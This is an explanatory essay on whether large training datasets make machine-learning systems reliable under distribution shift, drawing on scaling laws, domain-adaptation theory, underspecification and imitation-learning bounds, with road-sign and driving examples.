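# Are large training datasets enough for machine-learning systems to work in real-world conditions?

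## Training data, deployment conditions and the claim that volume is enough

Machine learning builds software by fitting a mathematical function to examples instead of having a programmer write the rules. The fitted function, or model, takes an input such as a photograph and returns an output such as the name of the object in it. Developers gather the examples at certain times and places and then use the model at others, where the light, equipment and people may differ. Some researchers hold that a large enough set of examples makes the model reliable under those new conditions too. Others think the model also needs more varied data, simulators, practice with feedback, or hand-designed components.

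### Fitting a model and testing it

Suppose a team wants a road-sign classifier. It photographs 100,000 signs in a sunny city and attaches a label to each photograph, the correct name of the sign. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers, its parameters, often many millions of them. A training program runs a handful of photographs through the formula, compares the answers with the labels, and computes a loss, a number that grows as the answers get worse. It then nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, takes the next handful, and repeats. What it drives down is the average

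$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big),$$

where $x_i$ is a photograph, $y_i$ its label, $f_\theta$ the model with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ the loss. Only the $n$ photographs in the collection enter this sum.

A low average error on the training photographs proves little by itself, since a model with enough parameters can memorise them. So before training, the team sets aside a random tenth of the collection as a held-out test set. If the model gets 99% of those photographs right, that score is a fair estimate of its accuracy on further photographs taken in the same way, because the random split gives both parts the same mix of streets, cameras and sunlight. But if the collection has no snow in it, neither does the test set, and the score doesn't measure how well the model would recognise snow-covered signs.

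Real sign datasets have this gap. *Cross-domain Multi-step Thinking* (2024) tested a recognition method on five datasets that were all collected in sunny weather. Temel, Chen and AlRegib (2019), in *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions*, had already found that existing datasets were limited in the type and severity of the difficulties they contained. The effect of a given difficulty on accuracy is hard to predict. In *CURE-TSR* (2017), which graded conditions by severity, darkening the image made hardly any difference, but severe blur or bad exposure cut the accuracy of every baseline classifier by at least 27%, and even the mildest level of video-compression error cut it by at least 30%.

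### Distribution shift

The distribution of a setting, written $P(x,y)$, describes how often each pair of input $x$ and correct output $y$ occurs there. A distribution shift is a difference between the training distribution and the distribution where the model is used. Test data are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the training distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they don't.

Researchers sort shifts by which part of $P(x,y)$ changes. $P(y\mid x)$ is the probability of each correct output given the input, and $P(x\mid y)$ is the probability of each input given the correct output.

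- In covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes and $P(y\mid x)$ does not: snow on a stop sign alters the picture, but the sign still means stop.
- In label shift, $P(y)$ changes and $P(x\mid y)$ does not: the snowy city has far more ice-warning signs, each looking just as it would in the sunny one.
- In concept shift, $P(y\mid x)$ itself changes: if the model must output the speed limit in kilometres per hour, a red-ringed "50" means 50 in Germany and about 80 in Britain, where the number is in miles.

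Real changes between training and deployment tend to combine covariate shift and label shift. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that critics have found pure covariate shift and pure label shift insufficient as assumptions for common tasks, and it studies shifts that combine the two. In the snowy city, for example, signs turn white and ice warnings become more common at the same time.

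*The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) describes covariate shift as a lack of data points in the training set, which developers can fix by adding more where possible. That seems right as long as the new points cover the conditions that were missing. If the training set lacks photographs taken in bad weather, another million sunny ones will not help. Concept shift is a greater problem for the claim that volume is enough, because a model cannot learn from German photographs, however many it has, that the British figure is in miles. It needs British labels or an extra input that identifies the country.

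Coverage is the extent to which the training data contain the situations that arise in use, and a dataset can have many examples but poor coverage. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) measures the effect of this with ten datasets from real applications. In one of them, which has some 456,000 examples, a model that finds tumours in tissue slides scored 93.2% on slides from the hospitals that supplied its training data and 70.3% on slides from a new hospital. Part of that drop could come from harder slides at the new hospital. For some of the other datasets, Koh and colleagues controlled for test difficulty by training a second model on a mix of data from the original and new conditions, then giving both models the same test from the new conditions. The model with mixed training data was more accurate, scoring 48.6% rather than 32.3% in the worst region for satellite images labelled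 by land use, and 63.3% rather than 49.6% for spotting wheat heads in field photographs.

However, Koh and colleagues chose datasets that showed a large drop in performance and left out several that did not, including one on recognising objects from a car in different locations. Their benchmark is good evidence that distribution shift can greatly reduce performance, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

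### Four things that "more data" can mean

The simplest way to enlarge a training dataset is to add more examples of the same kind, such as a second 100,000 photographs from the same sunny streets. The added photographs reduce errors caused by having too small a sample of those streets.

Adding more kinds of situations to a dataset, rather than just more examples, widens its coverage. The dataset in *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) spans more than 60 countries and includes thunderstorms, violent rain and hail, although clear-weather driving dominates it with 176,238 sequences.

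A team can also spend its money on better labels without adding photographs. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) reports that about 20% of the labels are wrong in JFT-300M, Google's internal collection of 300 million images.

Finally, a system's own actions can affect the data it receives. A car that drifts towards the kerb gets camera images from beside the kerb, which are rare in recordings of competent drivers. This problem arises when a car uses a sign classifier's answers to brake and steer, but not when the classifier runs alone, because then its answers don't affect which sign comes next.

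The same distinction applies to testing. In open-loop evaluation, the tester compares a system's outputs with a fixed recording, for instance its steering angles with those of the human who drove the route. In closed-loop evaluation, the system acts in a simulator or on a road, and each action affects the inputs it receives next. A one-degree steering error in a closed-loop test may therefore put the car in the wrong lane ten seconds later, whereas an open-loop test would record only the one-degree error.

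### The case for volume

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, 2009), by three Google researchers, is the classic statement of the claim that volume is enough. It reviewed speech recognition and machine translation and concluded that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less. The main example was a trillion-word collection of web text that Google had released in 2006. The text was full of spelling mistakes and broken sentences, and nobody had annotated it by hand, but it was a million times larger than the Brown Corpus, the standard collection of an earlier generation, and the researchers judged that its size outweighed its faults. They also cited a program that fills holes in photographs with pieces of other photographs, which did poorly when it had thousands of photographs to draw on but quite well, using the same algorithm, when it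 had millions.

"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" attributes the success of large datasets to their coverage, which it treats as a result of volume alone. The number of possible sentences or images is astronomical, but people care about only a finite number of distinctions, so for many tasks "a billion or so examples" come close to a closed set of everything that matters. Rare events are common when taken together, and a large enough collection includes them.

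Halevy and colleagues attached a condition, though. Translation and transcription suited the approach because people already do both every day for their own reasons and leave behind huge records of inputs with correct outputs. Tasks without such a record need slow and expensive annotation. A second condition is that the data must be drawn from the situations the system will face. A situation that turns up once in a million photographs will appear about ten times in ten million, but if the camera never leaves the sunny city, even a collection a thousand times larger will contain no snow.

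*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is also often cited for this conclusion, but does not quite support it. Sutton argued from seventy years of AI research that general methods which exploit growing computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of the subject. His cases are chess, where massive search defeated the world champion in 1997, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The essay is a serious argument against the engineered components that some developers would add to a learned system. But the two methods he expects to keep scaling are search and learning, and the learning includes self-play, in which a program plays games against itself and learns from the data its own actions produce. Sutton mentions huge training sets only once, when discussing speech recognition, and never claims that a passive recording of the world is sufficient.

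The quantitative support comes from scaling laws, fitted formulas for how error falls as data, model size or computation grows. For data the usual form is a power law with a floor:

$$\varepsilon(m) = \alpha\, m^{\beta} + \gamma$$

In this equation, $\varepsilon$ is the error on held-out data, $m$ is the number of training examples, $\alpha$ is a constant of the problem, $\beta$ is a negative exponent that sets how steeply error falls, and $\gamma$ is the error that remains however large $m$ gets. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained models on successively larger slices of the same datasets, each about double the last. With very few examples, the models did no better than guessing. After that, error fell along a power law in every domain they tried. They expect error in real applications to level off eventually at a floor,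 $\gamma$, probably due in part to wrong labels, but their experiments did not reach it. The last two columns below are calculated from their exponents, with $\gamma$ set to zero.

| Task | Error measure | Exponent $\beta$ | Fall in error when data double | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Wrong first answer | −0.309 | 19% | about 9 times |
| Speech recognition | Wrong characters | −0.299 | 19% | about 10 times |
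| German–English translation | Wrong tokens (word pieces) | −0.128 | 8% | about 225 times |
| Predicting the next word | Cross-entropy loss | −0.066 | 4% | about 39,000 times |

Later work on language models found a similar pattern. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found an exponent of about −0.095 for data, so each doubling of the data lowers the loss by about 6%. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) fitted the loss with the widely used formula $E + A/N^{a} + B/D^{b}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens; more data shrinks only the last term. Both results are empirical fits to past training runs. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the 2022 formula becomes less accurate the further it is extrapolated to larger runs.

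Such curves are weaker evidence about a new setting than their smoothness suggests. Hestness and colleagues shuffled each dataset before slicing it so that every slice would have a similar distribution, and they scored every model on one validation set, in most cases from the same source. The table therefore shows the effect of adding more examples of the same kind, measured on in-distribution data.

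Some better evidence supports the claim that volume is enough. Kaplan and colleagues also took models trained on one collection of web pages and tested them on books, Wikipedia and a general web crawl. The loss on these texts was higher than the in-distribution loss by a roughly constant amount, so the two fell in parallel. However, they showed this for larger models, not for larger datasets, and a broad scrape of the web probably contains plenty of prose much like an encyclopaedia's. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, found that prior training on a large body of text has an effect like multiplying the size of a small dataset from the target task. They believe that the exponents in their formula partly reflect how close the two distributions are. Data from elsewhere can therefore substitute for data from the new setting, though probably less effectively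 the more the two differ.

### Three versions of the claim

"Volume is enough" can mean three things, each stronger than the one before:

1. Data volume improves performance in real-world conditions.
2. Data volume improves it enough for the use in question.
3. Developers need nothing else: no deliberate variety, no simulation, no practice with feedback, no engineered components.

To support the claim that more data improves performance in deployment, a study has to show out-of-distribution error falling as data grow. In-distribution curves make that plausible but don't show it. The claim that performance improves enough for use also requires an error threshold, and thresholds differ enormously. Misreading one sign in a hundred is acceptable in a photo-sorting app but probably not in a car. If sign reading followed the image-classification exponent in the table, getting from one error in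 a hundred to one in a thousand would take about 1,700 times as many photographs for the sunny city alone. The claim that developers need nothing except more data may be true of some tasks and false of others, so a single failure refutes it only as a general rule. Roboticists still disagree about whether it holds for machines that move.

Three kinds of evidence bear on these three claims, but no single kind settles them all. Mathematical results hold for every case that meets their assumptions, including untested ones. For example, *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) aims to bound the error in a new setting by the error in the old one plus a measure of the shift. Whether a given city meets the assumptions has to be checked separately.

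Controlled experiments can vary the amount of data and hold everything else fixed, which is the only clean way to attribute an improvement to volume. Their weakness is that the experimenter chooses how the test conditions differ from the training data. *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (2020) included 55 frames from a snowfall, and nearly all the baseline detectors failed on them. Adding noise to the training images and blurring the input did not hurt the paper's own method in daylight, but both made it worse in the snow.

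Records from real roads and clinics capture actual conditions and consequences, but many causes act at once. The sign-detection system in *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* missed 0.27% of signs in heavy snow and 0.52% in clear weather. The paper attributes the lower rate in snow to cars driving more slowly in bad weather, which gives the system more frames of each sign, so the result is not proof that broad training data solved the problem of detecting signs in snow.

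## What learning theory promises when conditions change

Learning theory is the mathematical study of when a model fitted to examples will work on new ones. It firmly supports using large datasets when the new examples come from the same distribution as the training data. When they come from a different distribution, some results show that more data will drive the model's error on them towards zero, while others show that more data will leave the error unchanged or even raise it. These results differ mainly in what they assume about how the distribution changes.

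### The guarantee for a single distribution

Suppose a team fixes a classifier in advance and tests it on $m$ independent examples from one distribution. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits how far the measured error $\hat\varepsilon$ can stray from the true error $\varepsilon$:

$$\Pr\big[\,|\hat\varepsilon-\varepsilon|\ge t\,\big]\le 2e^{-2mt^2}$$

With 10,000 examples, the two differ by less than 1.4 percentage points with 95% probability. With a million, they differ by less than 0.14 points. This bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt m$, so a hundred times as much data makes it ten times smaller.

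Training complicates this, because the program picks a classifier after seeing the examples and may pick one that fits only those examples. The guarantee therefore has to hold for every classifier the program could have picked. The number of examples needed grows with the VC dimension $d$ of that set, which is the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible combination. A linear classifier that uses 1,600 word counts has $d = 1{,}601$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the gap between training error and true error is at most about $\sqrt{d/m}$ for $m$ examples, so the bound for this classifier reaches one percentage point at about 16 million examples. Actual gaps are often much smaller, since the bound covers the worst case.

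The guarantee holds for photographs, X-rays or text, but only if the examples are independent and the distribution they come from stays the same. Consecutive video frames are not independent, so a million of them from one car contain far less information than a million separate photographs.

### A bound for a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how much of this guarantee survives a change of distribution. They call the training setting the source domain $S$ and the setting of use the target domain $T$. For every classifier $h$ in the available set $H$,

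$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{H\Delta H}(S,T)+\lambda .$$

The first term on the right is the error in the source domain. The second, $\tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H}$, measures how much the two domains differ. It is the largest difference between the domains in how often any two classifiers in $H$ disagree with each other. If a classifier that uses colour and one that uses shape disagree on 1% of sunny road signs and 40% of snowy ones, this term is at least 0.39. The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in $H$ can achieve.

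More source data can lower the source error towards the best that $H$ allows and give a more precise estimate of the divergence, but they don't reduce the divergence itself or affect $\lambda$. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives a simplified version of the bound, in which the sample size $n$ appears in one term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. The terms for the average difference between the two labelling rules and the distance between the two distributions don't contain $n$.

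Since this is an upper bound, a large divergence does not prove that a classifier will fail on the target, and training may happen to find one that works in snow. A large $\lambda$ is more serious because, by definition, $\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_T(h)\ge\lambda$ for every classifier in $H$. If $\lambda$ is 0.2, a classifier with almost no source error must get at least about 20% of target examples wrong, however much source data it was trained on.

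Ben-David and colleagues also asked how much weight training should give to source examples when some labelled target examples are available. For a linear classifier with $d = 1{,}601$ and a total divergence of 0.715, ignoring the source data altogether minimises the bound once there are about 3,130 target examples, even if the source data are infinite. They chose those values to resemble an experiment on Amazon reviews, in which a model trained partly on reviews of other products judged whether clothing reviews were positive. Training on more distant products gave higher error on clothing, and the weighting that minimised an approximation to the bound also gave low test error. The figure of 3,130 comes from minimising a loose bound, so it is better read as an illustration than as a rule for how many examples to collect.

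### When the relation between input and answer changes

A one-dimensional example shows what concept shift does to the value of data. Suppose the training examples follow $y = x$, the examples in use follow $y = bx$, and $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1. With unlimited training data, a model learns the slope 1 exactly, and its mean squared error in use is

$$\mathbb E\big[(x-bx)^2\big]=(1-b)^2 .$$

A model that has no data and always predicts zero has an error of $b^2$. At $b = 0.8$, the error is 0.64 with no data and 0.04 with unlimited data, so data help a great deal. At $b = 0.4$, the error is 0.16 with no data and 0.36 with unlimited data, so data make the model worse. The two errors are equal at $b = \tfrac12$.

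Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2024), in *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, derived the corresponding result for ridge regression, a linear model with many inputs whose training penalises large coefficients. Let $\beta$ be the true coefficients in training and $\tilde\beta$ those in use, with $\theta$ the angle between them and $\kappa$ the length of $\tilde\beta$ divided by that of $\beta$. For uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, the errors with no data and with unlimited data are

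$$R_0=\kappa^2\|\beta\|^2,\qquad R_\infty=(1-2\kappa\cos\theta+\kappa^2)\,\|\beta\|^2 .$$

More data therefore help if $\kappa\cos\theta>\tfrac12$, which the paper calls weak concept shift, and hurt if $\kappa\cos\theta<\tfrac12$, which it calls strong. If the penalty is optimal for in-distribution data, the error moves in only one direction as data grow, so under strong shift every addition increases it. Label noise affects how fast the error changes but not the threshold. If the coefficients change direction but not length, more data help only when the angle between old and new is less than 60 degrees. If some inputs keep their effect and the rest lose it entirely, more data help only when more than half keep it.

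The results are more complicated when inputs have unequal variances, because a model needs fewer examples to learn the effects of the inputs that vary most. If the shift affects the inputs that vary least, error in use can fall at first as the dataset grows, then rise as the model starts to learn relations that no longer hold. A developer who sees improvement over the first few doublings of a dataset therefore cannot safely assume that it will continue. If the shift affects the inputs that vary most, the error can rise first and fall later.

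Nguyen and colleagues found a similar effect in a simple classifier trained on 10,000 to 60,000 images of handwritten digits or clothing. They broke the test images into components, patterns of pixels ranked by how much they vary, and shuffled the low-ranked components between images so that these no longer indicated the label. When few components remained intact, models trained on more images scored lower. The shift was artificial, and the theory is exact only for linear models with very many inputs. Predicting zero is also a strange alternative to a trained model, since a developer who suspected that $b$ was 0.4 would collect new labels. The result at $b = 0.8$ may matter more in practice. There, the error stays at 0.04 however many old examples the team adds, but the team could find the right slope with a few examples from the new setting.

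### Wrong labels and nuisance features

More data can also hurt when the true relation stays the same. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) studied training sets with some wrong labels and many nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the answer. The title plays on "accuracy on the line", the common finding that models with higher ID accuracy also have higher OOD accuracy.

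A model that fits its training data perfectly also fits the wrong labels. The relevant features cannot explain those labels, so the model must memorise them by putting weight on nuisance features. A larger dataset with the same rate of labelling errors contains more wrong labels, and memorising them takes more nuisance features with larger weights. On in-distribution (ID) data, the small contributions of these features tend to cancel out and the extra examples improve the estimate of the relevant feature, so accuracy rises. But if the nuisance features all shift when the model is deployed, their contributions can add up and change its prediction.

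For a linear classifier, Sanyal and colleagues proved that this happens under three conditions:

- The classifier puts appreciable weight on each nuisance feature that it uses, with a smallest weight of $\tau$ and a largest of $M$.
- The shift on average pushes those features against the classifier's weights, with a strength $\gamma$.
- The classifier's correct answers have small margins, so that such a push can overturn them.

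If the classifier uses $k$ nuisance features, the shift overturns a correct positive answer with probability at least

$$1-e^{-\Gamma},\qquad \Gamma=\frac{k\,(\tau\gamma-C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2},$$

where $C$ is the largest margin and $\sigma$ describes the spread of the shift. As $k$ grows, this probability approaches 1. The proof also assumes that the shift leaves the relevant features alone, so the failure does not depend on the task having changed.

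In a simulation with one relevant feature and 299 nuisance features, larger datasets raised both ID and OOD accuracy when the labels were correct. With label noise, larger datasets raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy. The researchers then trained more than 400 neural networks on satellite images in which region and label were correlated, and added label noise with a probability of 0.5. Among networks that fitted every noisy label, those with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. Among networks that did not, for example because of early stopping or stronger regularisation, higher ID accuracy went with higher OOD accuracy, as usual, though the relation was weaker than with clean labels.

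The satellite comparison varied the networks and their training settings rather than the number of images, so the evidence about dataset size comes from the simulation. Large datasets do contain wrong labels (an estimated 20% in JFT-300M), but this mechanism takes full effect only if a model memorises them, which developers can prevent. Experiments, including those on tabular data, are needed to show whether ID and OOD accuracy diverge in ordinary datasets.

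### Models that fit equally well and differ in use

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) drew attention to a problem that can arise even when the labels are correct and the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but behave differently in use.

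Two input features are enough to show it. Let the correct output be $y = x_1$, and suppose that a second feature $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ in the training data, as redness might always accompany the octagonal shape of a stop sign. Every model of the form

$$f_w(x)=w\,x_1+(1-w)\,x_2$$

then has zero error in training and zero error on the held-out test set, whatever the value of $w$. Now suppose that in use the two features are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The error becomes $2(1-w)^2$. It is 0 for the model that relies on $x_1$ alone, 0.5 for the model that splits its weight equally, and 2 for the model that relies on $x_2$ alone, which is twice the error of always predicting zero.

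A billion more examples with $x_1 = x_2$ would not favour any of these models over the others. Details of the training procedure determine which one is learned, such as the random starting values of the parameters or a penalty on large weights (which here would give $w = \tfrac12$). With noiseless labels, a single example in which the features differ would be enough to determine $w$. The divergence term of Ben-David and colleagues also measures this situation, where two classifiers agree throughout the source domain and disagree in the target.

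### Rare events

Even without distribution shift, a dataset can lack situations that matter. If an event occurs independently and on average once per million hours of driving, 500,000 hours of recordings contain an average of 0.5 instances, and the probability that they contain none is $e^{-0.5}\approx 0.61$. A 95% chance of recording at least one instance requires about three million hours, and one instance is unlikely to be enough to learn from.

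One such event barely affects the average error, so the standard guarantee offers little assurance about it. But if there are 1,000 different kinds of event, each occurring about once per million hours, a car will meet one of them about every thousand hours. The 500,000 hours of recordings will lack about 607 of the 1,000 kinds, so the car will meet a kind absent from its training data about once every 1,650 hours.

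Collecting more data works in this example. Five million hours of recordings would miss only about seven kinds, which supports what Halevy and colleagues argued about rare events. However, the calculation assumes that the recordings sample the same roads, seasons and drivers that the system will encounter in deployment.

### When more data are enough

Under covariate shift the correct answer for each input stays the same, and more source data can be sufficient. Suppose that no kind of input is more than $W$ times as common in use as in training. Then

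$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le W\,\varepsilon_S(h),$$

because each input on which the model errs counts at most $W$ times as heavily in use. If the model can represent the true relation and training finds it as data grow, the source error goes to zero and takes the target error with it. The ridge-regression formulas agree. When $\tilde\beta=\beta$, the error in use with unlimited data is zero even if the inputs have a different distribution, provided that the training inputs vary in every direction that matters. Along a direction in which they do not vary, the model learns nothing, and its error there persists.

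The factor $W$ also shows why it often takes less data to cover the conditions of use than to make up for poor coverage with volume. Suppose snow appears in one training photograph in a thousand but in one in ten during use, so that $W$ is about 100. To bring the guaranteed error in use down to the present ID error, the team would have to cut the ID error a hundredfold. That would take about three million times as many photographs at the image-classification exponent that Hestness and colleagues measured. The team could instead collect photographs with the same share of snow as in use, which would bring $W$ down to 1. This is a worst-case calculation because it assumes that all the model's errors may fall on snowy signs, but one would expect many of them to fall there.

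Varied data can also help a model avoid relying on spurious features. The aim is invariant prediction, which uses features whose relation to the correct answer is the same in every setting. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) gives the example of hospitals where the proportion of smokers may differ while the relation between smoking and the outcome stays the same. Assuming that some features have such a stable relation is weaker than assuming covariate shift, which requires the relation to hold for all the inputs taken together, including any spurious ones.

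Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, argue that ordinary training can come close to an invariant predictor if the training domains differ enough. In their example a causal feature $z_1$ produces the output $y$ with noise of variance $b$, and a spurious feature $z_2$ is a copy of $y$ with noise of variance $c$. With unlimited data, ordinary regression gives $z_2$ the weight

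$$\frac{b}{b+c}.$$

This weight falls as $z_2$ becomes less reliable. Zheng and Teng set $b=1$ and compared three domains, with $c$ equal to 1, 2 and 3, against thirty domains, with $c$ running from 1 to 30. For pooled data the formula uses the average of $c$, so the weight on the spurious feature falls from 0.33 to about 0.06, and in their experiment the learned model moved closer to the true one. A single domain with $c = 15.5$ would have given the same weight as the thirty domains. The weight falls here because $z_2$ is a poor guide in much of the training data, and adding varied domains is one way to make it so.

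Their image experiment gives more modest support. It uses handwritten digits in two classes, coloured so that the colour usually matches the class in training but mostly contradicts it in the unseen test domain. When the colour was wrong in 10% of images in one training domain and 20% in the other, ordinary training scored 28.3% on the unseen domain. Raising the 20% to 50% lifted the score to 49.5%. That is a large gain, but the new score is no better than guessing between two classes, and a model trained on greyscale images scored 64.5%. Zheng and Teng used only synthetic data. Their general theorem is hard to rely on because it is stated as a limit on the error of every estimator, apparently including one that ignores its data.

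Avoiding unstable features can also reduce accuracy. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019) showed in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* that stability under shift trades off against average performance. In Zheng and Teng's example with $b = c = 1$, a model that uses both features has a mean squared error of 0.5 as long as nothing changes, while a model that uses only the causal feature has an error of 1. The stable model is the better choice only if the developer expects the shift to be large enough.

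### The assumptions that decide between these results

The most important assumption is that the relation between input and correct answer stays the same, or that the input contains enough information to reveal when it has changed. If this assumption fails, adding more old data cannot remove the resulting error. The favourable results also require a training distribution that gives some probability to every kind of input that occurs in use, including cases in which spurious and causal features predict different answers, a model that can represent the true relation, and a training procedure that does not memorise wrong labels. If all these assumptions hold, adding data is eventually enough, though it may take a very large amount when the relevant inputs are rare.

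A developer can check some of this without labels from the new setting. Ben-David and colleagues estimated divergence by training a classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs. If the classifier can easily tell them apart, the domains are far apart. But a developer cannot detect a changed relation between inputs and labels, or a large $\lambda$, from unlabelled inputs alone. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate $\lambda$ accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier.

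All of these results also assume that a system's actions don't affect the distribution of inputs it receives in use. That assumption is unreasonable for a system that steers a car, where errors can build up over a sequence of actions.

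## Why systems that act can fail on good recorded data

A team can build a driving system by recording a skilled driver, called the expert, and training a model to produce the expert's steering and braking from each camera image. This is called imitation learning, and its simplest form, behaviour cloning, treats the recordings as ordinary labelled examples. The resulting rule for turning observations into actions is called a policy. Even if the roads, weather and car stay the same, the policy can face a different distribution of images in use than in training, because its own actions affect what the camera sees next.

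### How one error leads to the next

Suppose the expert always kept within 20 centimetres of the middle of the lane. On one bend the imitator steers slightly too little, and the car ends up 30 centimetres from the middle. No training image shows the road from there, so another steering error is more likely and will probably be larger. That error may take the car 50 centimetres from the middle, even further from any position in the recordings.

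Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this can cost. Let a task last $T$ steps (its horizon), let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let $\varepsilon$ be the imitator's average error rate in the states that the expert visits. Until its first error, the imitator does exactly what the expert would have done. The chance that it errs at all during the run is therefore at most $T\varepsilon$. In the worst case it never recovers and pays the full cost at every remaining step, of which there are at most $T$. Multiplying the two gives

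$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon ,$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost of a run, $\hat\pi$ the imitator and $\pi^*$ the expert. At an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, the extra term is 10, out of a possible 100. A classifier with the same error rate on 100 separate photographs would make 0.1 errors on average.

Some problems do show this quadratic growth. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites an example in which a model predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. In training, the model always receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own last output. With an error rate of 0.001 in training, the paper's formula gives about 4.7 expected errors over 100 items.

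More recordings lower $\varepsilon$ and therefore the bound. But reducing the extra term from 10 to 0.1 this way would require an error rate a hundred times smaller.

### DAgger: labels for the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues proposed a different use of the expert's time. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), works in rounds:

1. The team records the expert and trains a first policy.
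2. That policy controls the system, sometimes sharing control with the expert, and the team records the states it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of those states with the action he or she would have taken.
4. The team adds these examples to all the earlier ones, trains a new policy on the whole set, and returns to step 2.

At the end, the team keeps the policy that performs best in validation. The training data now include the view from 30 centimetres off centre, with the correct steering attached. With enough rounds and unlimited runs in each, one of the policies satisfies

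$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+u\,T\,\varepsilon_N+O(1).$$

Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest error rate any single policy could achieve on the states from all $N$ rounds, and $O(1)$ is a term that does not grow with the horizon. The factor $u$ is the most one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. It may be around 1 for a car that has drifted slightly, but it can be as large as $T$ for a car at the edge of a cliff, which makes the bound quadratic again.

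With $u = 1$ and the same error rate of 0.001, the leading term is 0.1 instead of 10. Both numbers come from worst-case bounds, not forecasts. The comparison somewhat favors DAgger because it omits the $O(1)$ term and assumes that the learner's states are as easy to fit as the expert's.

DAgger seems to help by widening the range of states that have expert labels. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026), a study of planning problems, reports that DAgger lowered average costs but that further queries to the expert brought diminishing returns, probably because the labelled states already covered the relevant ones. For one type of expert, DAgger also more than doubled the training time.

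### When recordings avoid the quadratic cost

Ross and Bagnell's bound takes the error rate as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) instead asked how many recordings an imitator needs, and found conditions under which plain imitation avoids the quadratic penalty. A simple case shows why. Suppose there are $K$ candidate policies, one of which is the expert's, and each applies one fixed rule at every step. Training picks a candidate that matches the expert throughout $n$ recorded runs. A candidate that would depart from the expert somewhere in a fraction $p$ of runs has a chance of at most $(1-p)^n\le e^{-pn}$ of passing this test. With 95% probability, then, the chosen policy has

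$$p\le\frac{\ln(20K)}{n},$$

and its extra cost is at most $Tp$. For a million candidates, 10,000 runs and 100 steps, that comes to 0.17. The cost is linear in the horizon because a longer run also gives training more steps on which to reject a bad candidate.

Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, interpret the 2024 result as closing the apparent gap between behaviour cloning and interactive methods, as long as the learner can represent the expert's policy accurately. The quadratic penalty remains in some other settings. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) lists a lower bound that grows with $T^2$ for problems in which knowing the right action in one state doesn't help predict the right action in another.

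The favourable result supports the case for more data, but it covers only the shift that the imitator itself creates. It assumes that, in use, the imitator starts from the same kinds of situation as in the recordings and that its environment responds to actions in the same way.

### Continuous actions

These guarantees are based on counting each action as either right or wrong, which suits a choice between words or chess moves. But a steering angle is a real number, and an imitator will almost never reproduce it exactly. It would therefore be counted wrong at almost every step, and the guarantees would put no useful limit on how badly it could drive. For steering, it matters more whether small inaccuracies stay small or grow.

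They can grow exponentially, as Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved. Their result holds even for a system in which disturbances die away by themselves, with an expert whose smooth corrections also make them die away. In the worst case, the imitator's extra cost is at least proportional to

$$1.05^{T}\,\varepsilon_n ,$$

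up to a ceiling, where $\varepsilon_n$ is the error that a good learner achieves on the expert's states after $n$ recordings. The factor is about 130 at 100 steps and about 17,000 at 200. In one case that the theorem covers, $\varepsilon_n$ falls as $1/\sqrt n$. Each additional 100 steps then takes about 17,000 times as many recordings to keep this lower bound where it was.

The proof uses two systems that the learner does not have enough data to tell apart. Each has its own expert, whose corrections steady that system but would destabilise the other. An imitator that did nothing would leave both systems stable, but it would not behave like either expert. Copying the corrections closely enough to match the recordings makes one of the systems unstable. In a simulation of such a system, purely random actions had larger errors at first than the learned policies, but eventually did better than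 all of them because those errors did not build up.

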